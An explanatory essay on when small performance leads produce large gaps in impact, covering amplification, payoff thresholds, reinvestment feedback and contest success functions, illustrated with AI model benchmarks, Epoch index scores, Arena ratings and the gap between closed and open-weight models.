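# How small performance leads become large gaps in impact, and when they do not

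## What it means for a small lead to produce a large gap

Rewards are proportional to performance in some competitions but not in others. A bricklayer on piece rates who lays five per cent more bricks than a colleague earns five per cent more, but a sprinter who is five per cent faster than everyone else wins every race, and a builder with a slightly better bid gets the whole contract. Economists have studied such disproportionate rewards in labour markets, patent races and software, and military theorists have studied them in battle. Researchers on artificial intelligence now ask whether a company or state that is only slightly ahead in developing it could end up with most of the income or most of the power.

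### Performance and impact

Performance is what a competitor can do on a stated measure, such as bricks laid per hour or the share of test questions a program answers correctly. Impact is the income, users, territory or power the competitor obtains from it. A lead is a difference in performance, expressed as a ratio, a difference in score or a length of time. An impact gap is a difference in impact.

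Amplification is the percentage difference in impact that goes with a 1 per cent difference in performance. For the bricklayers, it is one. If pay rose with the square of output, amplification would be about two, and a 5 per cent lead in output would bring about 10 per cent more pay (1.05² = 1.1025). If pay rose with the tenth power of output, the same lead would bring about 63 per cent more (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Amplification can also be below one, which makes the gap in impact smaller than the lead.

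The same lead can produce a large gap for one person and a small one for another. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One has to check the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible within that interval. The success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so as models improve, this engineer notices less and less difference between the best model and a cheaper one. The other engineer wants to hand over the longest possible task, and task length has no ceiling. The paper proves a general version of the first engineer's case. When a measure has an upper bound, a developer whose computing power grows quickly and one whose computing power grows slowly both approach the same limit. The gap between them widens at first and eventually vanishes, though this may take a long time. In chess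 against human opponents, it has already vanished, because a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion and a stronger engine gives no further advantage.

### Three ways a small lead can matter

A small lead can produce a large gap because payoffs rise steeply with performance, because a prize goes to whoever comes first, or because the winner's gains further improve their performance.

Long tasks give a clear case of a steep curve. Suppose a language model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. It then completes t steps with probability p^t, and the longest task it can finish with success rate s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and uses it to show how small gains in accuracy per step lengthen the tasks a model can finish. A model has an even chance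 of finishing 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step, and 138 steps at 99.5 per cent. Accuracy rises by about half a per cent and task length by 100 per cent, an amplification of roughly 200.

That number depends on how performance is measured. The same improvement cuts the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so someone who measured performance as steps per error would say that performance and task length had both doubled, which makes amplification about one. Both figures are correct, so an amplification figure is meaningless without a stated performance measure.

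The formula also simplifies by assuming that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the numbers, then tested them on keeping a running sum. All but the smallest models got the first step almost perfectly right, yet the larger ones kept going for many more turns, so models with nearly equal scores on a short test differed greatly on a long one. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they saw their own earlier ones. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem.

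A prize for first place works differently, because the size of the margin drops out altogether. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract for whichever model performs best. Two models may be converging on the same ceiling, and the one with more computing power behind it will still be ahead by a sliver on any given day and take the contract. (If luck affects the ranking, the better model only wins more often.)

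The lead itself does not change in either of these cases, so the two competitors can be exactly as far apart in performance when they meet again next year. The lead grows only when there is feedback, meaning that the winner uses what it has won to improve its performance.

Suppose firm A has a performance of 105 points, firm B has 100, and customers spend $205 million a year. Under a proportional rule, each point earns $1 million. Under a first-place rule, A receives the full $205 million. Under the reinvestment rule, each point again earns $1 million, and total spending grows with the firms' performance. Each firm puts all its income into research, and every $100 million of research improves performance by 10 per cent. In the first year, B therefore improves by 10 per cent and A by 10.5 per cent.

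| Payoff rule | A receives | B receives | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $105 million | $100 million | 5% |
| First place only | $205 million | nothing | 5% |
| Proportional and reinvested, after ten years | $772 million a year | $613 million a year | 26% |

In the reinvestment case, amplification stays at one throughout, so the gap in income widens only because the lead does. Reinvestment alone is not enough to widen the lead. If $100 million of research bought ten points instead of ten per cent, A would gain 10.5 points and B 10, and the lead would stay at 5 per cent. The lead widens only if a dollar of research buys more for the firm that is already ahead. This is the condition for superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises.

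Measured in time, even this lead stays constant. B starts about half a year behind A and is still about half a year behind after ten years. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo illustrates this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Whether A's lead has "grown" depends on whether the stakes follow distance or time. It is easy to switch between the two without noticing, and Kokotajlo's review retracts an earlier argument that did so.

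### Payoff thresholds

Impact can jump suddenly when performance has to reach some level before it is worth anything. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, calls this the argument from payoff thresholds. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in 2018, the group considers boats that improve a little every year. For a long time none can reach the next island, and then one more ordinary improvement gives somebody access to it. By the same reasoning, smooth progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do) might bring a sudden jump in economic value or in the ability to seize power.

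Transatlantic flight is a good historical example. Aeroplanes improved steadily in speed and range from 1903, but their speed made no difference to crossing the Atlantic until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight across, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that many years of small gains in speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once, when aeroplanes had enough range to make the crossing.

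AI Impacts nonetheless rates the argument as weak, for an economic reason. Suppose that guns become a hundred times more useful once they fire faster than 500 metres per second, and that existing guns fire at 100. A maker who passes 500 can charge a hundred times the price, so makers will put effort into the faster gun until it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When it arrives, the speed of guns jumps, but the maker's profit and the buyer's value for money hardly rise, because the better gun costs far more to make and to buy.

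If this is right, jumps should be rarer in things people care about directly than in technical details, and some evidence supports this. Across 38 technological trends, Grace counted an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in product features, such as the size of ships, and 0.7 in everything else. The sample is biased, because the researchers looked for trends that people thought had jumped.

Nuclear weapons support the gun story less well than they seem to. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that they put explosive power per kilogram about seven thousand years ahead of its previous trend. Yet an early bomb cost about $16,800, excluding development, for each ton of TNT it replaced, while the TNT cost about $10,500. So power per kilogram rose sharply and power per dollar did not, as the gun story predicts. But Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons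 cost-effective explosives?*, points out that the mechanism in the gun story cannot have been at work. A few years earlier even most physicists thought such a bomb impossible, so nobody had been waiting for the investment to become worthwhile. Power per dollar may also be the wrong measure, since one atomic bomb needs a single plane and the equivalent load of ordinary bombs needs many planes and crews.

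The counterargument therefore fails when makers do not see the threshold coming, which may well be the case in AI. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI progress to a pile of uranium in which each neutron releases slightly fewer or slightly more than one new neutron. The physics is the same in both cases, but at 0.99 new neutrons for each old one, a million neutrons dwindle to about forty after a thousand generations, while at 1.01 they grow to about twenty billion. The supplement argues that AI probably has such thresholds and that nobody knows where they are. The analogy shows the effect a threshold could have, but it is not evidence that one is near.

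Rivals also have to be able to raise their spending in time. About nine-tenths of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, went on factories and the production of fissile material, and a country that learned of the threshold from the first explosion could not build such factories in a month. Rivals also do not always know how close the others are. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues against the common assumption that great powers will see each other approaching a critical level of AI, citing the surprise over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and the recent surprise over the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

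Another difficulty would remain even with better forecasting. The gun story is about value for money, which does not decide wars. An army that has paid a hundred times the old price for a gun its enemy lacks may have made a poor bargain, but it still has the gun. When impact means power over others, spending can use up all the profit without narrowing the gap in power.

### Decisive strategic advantage

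In the extreme case, a small lead produces a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that whoever has this ability might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck. Arguments that the United States must outpace China in AI tend to assume that the technology could give one superpower such an advantage, an assumption that *Counter considerations on AI arms races* singles out for separate scrutiny.

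The opposing view is that AI will spread as industrial technology did, through trade and theft among many parties. Kokotajlo (2019) argues against this view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but first summarises it as the claim that the front-runner will always face others who are only slightly less powerful and who will form coalitions to restore the balance. On this view, a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap by one project. AI Impacts also thought a decisive advantage arguably required a large discontinuity. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, allowed that someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, but considered it less likely.

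A small lead can produce a large gap in impact even when progress is smooth. Suppose two developers are on the same curve, three months apart, and that at some level of capability an AI system can disable the other side's defences. The balance of power changes on the day the first developer reaches that level, and changes back three months later unless the leader has used the interval to stop the other from reaching it. Fogelson and colleagues make a related point about export controls on computer chips. If all that matters is reaching a fixed level, and the restricted country's hardware and methods keep improving, controls delay its arrival but do not prevent it. How much a delay matters depends on what the leader can do in that time.

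Human ability may be such a level. A system slightly worse than a person at a job may earn nothing from it, while a slightly better one may take it over. AI Impacts doubts that this would produce a jump, because people differ widely in skill and a machine overtakes them at different times on different tasks. That doubt is reasonable for an economy with millions of separate jobs, but less convincing where one contest settles everything, as in a war, because the effects of overtaking people at different times do not average out there.

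Someone who has to judge a particular lead can put five questions, in this order:

1. How large is the lead, and on what measure? Half a point of accuracy and a halving of errors can be the same fact.
2. What decides the winner? If luck plays a large part, a small lead shifts the odds only a little.
3. What does the winner get? It may be a share in proportion to performance, the whole prize, or a capability that the runner-up will also have by the spring.
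4. Does winning enlarge the lead? The winner has to be able to turn the gains into performance, and at a better rate than the loser can.
5. What can rivals do? They may copy the leader, join forces or obstruct it, or compete so hard that their combined spending uses up the prize.

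## Measuring a lead, with the AI developers as the example

Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have taken turns having the strongest public AI model, and several organisations publish estimates of how far ahead each model is. Some give the lead in points on an index, some as a ratio and some in months. These can all describe the same lead correctly and still give very different impressions of its size.

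### Differences, ratios and months

Task length is an easy measure to start with because it has a true zero. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to compare closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. Mozilla put the open models about 4.4 months behind. The task length of closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so closed models could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models could. If the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about 7 hours.

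If a measure doubles every d months, a lead of m months is a ratio of 2^(m/d), and a ratio of r is a lead of d × log₂(r) months.

A lead fixed in months becomes a larger ratio when progress speeds up. If the doubling time fell by half, to 2.75 months, the same 4.4-month lead would mean tasks about three times as long (1.74² ≈ 3.03). If the ratio stayed at 1.74 instead, the lead would shrink to 2.2 months. Even at a steady pace, the difference in hours grows. After another year of doubling every 5.5 months, 12 hours and 7 hours become about 54 and 31, so the gap widens from 5 hours to 23 while the ratio and the lead in months stay the same.

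### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) give a percentage of the available marks, and they stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

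expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from every available result. This lets it compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, through other models that were tested on both. It then sets the capability scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, is at 150.

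Since those two anchors are arbitrary, ratios of scores are meaningless. A score of 174 is 3 per cent higher than 169, but if Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the same lead would be 7 per cent. Differences between scores are more meaningful. Epoch AI says that a jump of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability* is more sceptical and compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions and a step from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130.

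A difference in points can be converted into a ratio on another measure. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point difference corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's task length. If that still holds, a five-point lead can be expressed in all the ways shown in the table below. The two benchmarks in the table, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes.

| How to state the lead | 169 against 174 |
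|---|---|
| Index points | 5 |
| Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | 87% against 91% |
| Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | 99.3% against 99.8% |
| Marks lost on ARC-AGI | 0.70% against 0.25%, a ratio of 2.8 |
| Length of task | twice as long |
| Time, at 14 points a year | 4.3 months |
| Time, at 6 points a year | 10 months |

The last two rows use growth rates that Epoch AI measured. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason before they answer. Models that don't reason first improved by 6 points a year. At the faster rate, a five-point lead therefore takes less than half as long to make up.

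### The lead at the top in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it set a record of 174 on the index. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress at the earlier trend.

The lead looks smaller when measured in time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), so its record was only 67 days old when Fable 5.2 broke it. Fable 5.2 then led alone for about a week. By 17 November, when Hong tested both models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it at the top of the index.

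The whole field usually takes four months to gain five points, but OpenAI took only eight days to match Anthropic's Fable 5.2. OpenAI's model must have been well advanced before Fable 5.2 came out, so most of the apparent lead came from the difference in release dates. Predicting how long a lead will last requires knowing what rivals already have in development, which a trend line doesn't show.

Five points is also not much larger than the error in the scores. Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June, scored 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The previous record, 161.7, was well inside that range. Models with overlapping intervals can still differ in capability, and in November Epoch AI adopted a method for estimating the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72 per cent chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude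 Opus 5.5, and a 99 per cent chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

A model's score can change after its release, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than it had in November, a drop equal to more than half of Fable 5.2's lead. Scores on other indices change too. Le Recul found that many comparisons had Fable 5.1 beating GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on a widely used index, but those figures came from an outdated version. On the current version, both models scored 53.

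Saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score close to 100 per cent, add a further error. In Epoch AI's formula a perfect score would require infinite capability, so it counts 100 per cent as 99.9. On ARC-AGI, this puts a model with a perfect score about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas counting 100 per cent as 99.99 would put it 44 points above. Tim H (2026) criticises the index on this point in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Epoch AI reduces the error by including only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent.

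### Closed and open-weight models

The gap between closed and open-weight models has lasted much longer than the gaps between the leading companies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, found the first public closed model that had scored at least as high, and counted the days from that model's release to 3 December. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

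The measured gap depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. It will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model, so "two months behind" and "three months behind" are both accurate descriptions of Kimi at different times.

Looking back in this way can also make a gap seem shorter than the difference in points suggests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.0 on the Epoch index. The first closed model to score at least that much was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 210 days earlier, which makes the lag about seven months. But the best closed model in June scored 162.5, and that lead of 10.5 points is equal to nine months at the usual trend of 14 points a year. The two estimates differ partly because Gemini 3 Pro scored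 a point above 152, and partly because the best scores then rose faster than the trend. Epoch AI gives the average gap in early 2026 as four months or 8 points, although 8 points would be nearly seven months at the usual trend.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well on Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older open models and looked for closed models that performed about as well. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, gave no figure in months in its overall verdict on one of those models, GLM-5.2,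 but judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. These findings are compatible because progress is fast enough for models a few months apart to differ significantly in capability.

These figures may understate how far behind the open models are. Epoch AI notes some evidence that their developers tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot study in advance. This difference is probably the best reason to treat three months as a low estimate.

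Extrapolating from one index is also risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin used the Artificial Analysis index to project that an open model would catch up with the closed ones on 3 December 2026, though the gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On that date, Raschka's count was 93 days.

### What the scores leave out

Every figure so far compares models that outsiders can test. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic, for example, did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so nobody could evaluate it independently, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Its public counterpart, Fable 5, was also hard to evaluate because its safety filters passed some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, including about 8 per cent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis’s tests. Testers had to decide whether to measure the model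 or the product that customers get.

A single score also hides differences between tasks. When GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, Lee found that it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering, so Fable 5.1 was ahead for a company that wanted a programmer.

On some work, a difference of a few points on the Epoch index goes with a large difference in results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test on real freelance projects, in which human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. The two models are less than four points apart on the index, but Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects. The lead looks much smaller when measured by failure rates, which were 84 per cent for Fable 5 and 94 per cent for GPT-5.5.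 Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3 per cent of projects, more than GPT-5.5, despite a slightly lower index score.

On other work the lead makes no difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but judges it not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Some work is still too hard for either of the leaders. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

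Cost can cancel or reverse a lead. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same price per token (the unit of text that developers charge for), but Le Recul calculated that the same task cost twice as much on one as on the other. In September Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60 per cent of the price. A buyer with a fixed budget could run the cheaper model more often and check its answers, which might well be worth more than three points. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

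Finally, a score measures one copy of a model. How much work a developer can get done also depends on how many copies it can run at once, which is roughly its computing capacity divided by the capacity each copy needs. If two developers have equally good and efficient models, the one with ten times the capacity can run ten times as many copies.

Differences in capacity are much larger than differences in scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and 10 per cent is in China, a ratio of about seven. Additions to capacity worldwide are growing about 2.5 times a year. If China's total grew at that rate, it would take about two years to reach the present American total (ln 7.2 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.2). By these measures, China is about three months behind in the quality of its best open model and about two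 years behind in the number of copies it could run.

The ratio is only a rough guide to the number of copies, because running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity is also shifting between the American companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Developers of open-weight models depend less on their own chips, because anyone with suitable hardware can run more copies.

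## From a gap in skill to a chance of winning

The better competitor does not always win. A model can lead on every index and still lose the next customer who compares it with a rival. To estimate how much a lead matters, we need a formula that converts the two competitors' strengths into a probability of winning. Economists call this a contest success function and apply it to lawsuits, elections, patent races, sport and war.

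### Decisiveness

The most widely used formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who applied it to lobbying in 1980. If two competitors have strengths x and y, the first one wins with probability

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. The table shows how a 5 per cent lead (x = 1.05, y = 1) affects the chance of winning at different values of r.

| Decisiveness r | Chance of winning | Expected winnings, relative to the rival's |
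|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 1.05 times |
| 10 | 62% | 1.63 times |
| 50 | 92% | 11.5 times |
| Without limit | 100% | everything |

The last column is (x/y)^r, so for small leads decisiveness is the same thing as amplification.

In *Contest functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) explain r in terms of luck. Each side's performance is its effort plus some luck, and the better performance wins. When luck matters far more than effort, r is close to zero and the contest is a lottery. As luck disappears, r grows without limit and the stronger side always wins, as in the simplest equations of combat.

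Research contests show how a low value can arise. Suppose firm A runs 105 experiments and firm B runs 100, every experiment is equally likely to produce the best design, and the firm with the best design gets the patent. A's chance of winning is 105/205, or 51 per cent, which is Tullock's formula with r = 1. Although the winner takes the whole prize, a 5 per cent lead in research hardly matters, because a single lucky experiment settles the result. A sprinter's times vary by much less than 5 per cent from day to day, so in a sprint the same lead nearly always wins.

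### Ratios and differences

In Tullock's formula only the ratio counts, so 105 against 100 gives the same chance as 210 against 200. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which only the difference counts:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning, as r does in the ratio form. With k = 0.04, a side at 105 beats one at 100 55 per cent of the time, and a side at 210 beats one at 200 60 per cent of the time. The two formulas also differ when one side makes no effort. Under the ratio form, that side always loses to an opponent who makes any effort, while under the difference form it has about a 2 per cent chance against an opponent at 100.

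Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited a battle under ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that stay fully effective. He thought the difference form suited contests in which the loser can find refuge, information is poor, or the winner gets tired. He also preferred the difference form for war because an army should gain most from extra troops when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. In the difference form, extra troops do help most when the armies are equal, but in the ratio form they help most while the army is still smaller. At r = 3, for example, that point comes when the army is 79 per cent of the enemy's size.

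In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) derived both formulas from general principles. He assumed that the chances add up to one, that more effort raises a competitor's own chance and lowers everyone else's, and that only efforts matter, so two competitors who swapped efforts would swap chances. The key axiom is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the contest between any two competitors does not depend on what a third one does. This fails if two of them gang up, or if a newcomer takes votes mainly from one side. The formula then depends on one further assumption. If multiplying everyone's effort by the same factor leaves the chances unchanged, the result is the ratio form. If adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves them unchanged, it is the difference form.

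The choice between the difference form and the ratio form depends largely on the scale used to measure the lead. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index fit only the difference form, because their ratios are meaningless. The ratio form in x is the difference form in the logarithm of x, so the two are the same formula on different scales. For example, if five index points always meant a doubling of task length, the difference form applied to points and the ratio form applied to task length would give identical odds.

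### Bradley–Terry and Elo

Rating systems rely on the same mathematics. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player i has a strength s, and player 1 beats player 2 with probability s₁/(s₁ + s₂). This is Tullock's formula with r = 1. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess, gives each player a rating R and puts player 1's chance at

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Setting s = 10^(R/400) turns the second formula into the first. The win rate in Elo therefore depends on the ratio of the players' strengths or, equivalently, the difference in their ratings. A lead of 100 points means a strength ratio of 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.78 and a win rate of 64 per cent. A lead of 400 points means a ratio of 10 and a win rate of 91 per cent.

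A rating gap depends on both the difference in skill and the decisiveness of the game, r, so you can't work out the skill difference from ratings alone. A 5 per cent lead in some underlying skill is worth about 8 points in a game where r = 1, 85 points where r = 10 and 424 where r = 50. A gap of 85 points could therefore come from a 5 per cent lead where r = 10 or a 63 per cent lead where r = 1.

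### Repetition

The stronger side is more likely to win a series than a single game, because its expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, while the luck in the total grows only with the square root of that number. A player with a 55 per cent chance in each game wins a best-of-7 series about 61 per cent of the time and a best-of-101 about 84 per cent. When players are almost evenly matched, a best-of-7 multiplies the stronger player's edge over 50 per cent by about 2.2, and a best-of-101 by about eight.

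Because of the square root, a very small lead takes many games to exploit. Halving the edge per game quadruples the number of games needed for the same chance of winning the series. At r = 1, a 5 per cent lead needs nearly 1,700 games to reach an 84 per cent chance.

These figures assume that luck in one game is independent of luck in the next. Suppose instead that conditions are set once for the whole series and are equally likely to give the player a 65 per cent or a 45 per cent chance of winning each game. The average is still 55 per cent, and the player wins a best-of-7 about 60 per cent of the time, almost as before. But the player now wins a best-of-101 only 58 per cent of the time, and the figure falls towards 50 per cent as the series gets longer, because the conditions increasingly decide the winner. An investor whose hundred bets all depend on the same interest rate faces the same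 shared luck.

Draws weaken the effect because fewer games count. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the formula with an extra constant in the denominator, which acts like a third contestant, "Nature", that wins whenever a game is drawn. If half the games in a 101-game match are drawn, about 50 decide it, and the stronger player's chance of winning the match falls from 84 per cent to about 76.

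Bradley–Terry ratings cannot represent cyclic match-ups. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 per cent of the time, the model gives all three the same strength and predicts 50 per cent for every match. The error grows with repetition. A would beat B in about 98 per cent of best-of-101 series, but the ratings would still predict 50 per cent.

### Spending that uses up the prize

So far the strengths have been fixed. If competitors can buy strength, each one's best spending depends on what the other spends. Suppose two equal rivals spend x and y on a prize worth V. The first expects a profit of Vp − x, and should keep spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings:

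V · r · x^(r−1) · y^r / (x^r + y^r)² = 1

Because the rivals are equal, x = y and the condition reduces to rV/(4x) = 1, so each spends rV/4. For a prize of $100 million at r = 1, each spends $25 million and expects a profit of $25 million. At r = 2, each spends $50 million for an even chance of winning the $100 million, so the expected profit is zero.

Above r = 2, spending rV/4 would lose money on average, so each rival would rather stay out. But if one stayed out, the other could win for almost nothing, and the first would want to come back in. No fixed amount is stable, so the rivals have to make their spending unpredictable, and on average they spend the entire prize between them. Adding competitors can also push total spending close to the value of the prize, even when the contest is less decisive. With n equal rivals and r = 1, total spending is V(n − 1)/n, so ten rivals use up 90 per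 cent of the prize.

A small lead has an odd effect here. Suppose each dollar A spends is 5 per cent more effective than a dollar of B's. Both still choose to spend the same amount, which is now r·p·(1 − p)·V. For a prize of $100 million:

| r | A's chance | Each spends | A's expected profit | B's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | $25.0m | $26.2m | $23.8m |
| 1.5 | 51.8% | $37.4m | $14.4m | $10.7m |
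| 1.9 | 52.3% | $47.4m | $4.9m | $0.3m |

At r = 1.9, A expects about 17 times B's profit, although its chance of winning is barely better than even. The ratio is so large because competition uses up nearly all of the prize's value, leaving little profit for either side. A's expected profit exceeds B's by less than $5 million, on a prize of $100 million. Relative profit can therefore exaggerate a lead when little profit is left.

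Real lobbyists spend much less than the theory suggests. Dickson and co-authors describe this "Tullock paradox", in which lobbying costs far less than the value of what it can win. Low decisiveness is one possible explanation. If two equal rivals together spent 5 per cent of the prize's value, the formula would imply r = 0.1.

Under Hirshleifer's difference form, both rivals may choose to spend nothing. If neither is spending, the first dollar adds only a little to a side's chance of winning, whereas under the ratio form it raises that chance from 50 to 100 per cent, which makes peace unstable. With k = 0.04 and a prize of 100, neither side gains by starting to spend, and each keeps an expected 50. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first spends about 66 and has a 93 per cent chance of winning. The second does better by spending nothing and keeping its 7 per cent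 chance than by fighting.

### What chatbot ratings imply

The best-known head-to-head contest between AI models is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site at first updated Elo ratings after every vote. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, which gave much more stable ratings. The ratings are still on the Elo scale, so Elo's formula still converts a gap in ratings into a win rate.

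On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for everyday text requests. The table gives the share of votes it should win against some other models, counting a tie as half a win. Kimi K3.1 Pro's rating comes from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the Chinese technology news site IT之家's weekly report on the rankings.

| Opponent | Rating | Expected share for Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) |
|---|---|---|
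| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 51.0% |
| Meta's Muse Wonder (4th) | 1,512 | 52.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (8th) | 1,502 | 53.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 54.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (29th) | 1,482 | 56.4% |

These leads are small enough that users would still prefer the model in 29th place in more than four comparisons out of ten. Arena also ranks models differently from the Epoch index, on which Fable 5.2 set the record in November, because Arena's voters judge which answer they like and many everyday requests are easy for all these models.

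The differences are larger on harder work. Fable 5.2 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 20 points on text, which implies that it would win 53 per cent of the votes. On Arena's separate leaderboard for web development, it leads by 141 points, which implies 69 per cent of the votes, though at a slightly different setting. It also leads OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra there by 58 points, which implies 58 per cent, although the two roughly tied on the Epoch index. A lead of about three months can therefore make almost no difference when someone asks for a recipe, but a considerable difference when they want a website built.

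First place on the text board is too close to call. IT之家 gives a margin of error of 10 points for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had 4,262 votes, and 5 points for Gemini 4 Argon. By the arithmetic of repeated comparisons, a model that was really seven points better would need about 9,500 direct votes against the other to have a 97.5 per cent chance of being ahead in the count. A model's place can also change a lot while its rating hardly moves. In early September, IT之家 reported Claude Fable 5 in first place with 1,507 points, two points ahead of the next model. By late November it had lost three points and was sixth, because higher-rated models had arrived.

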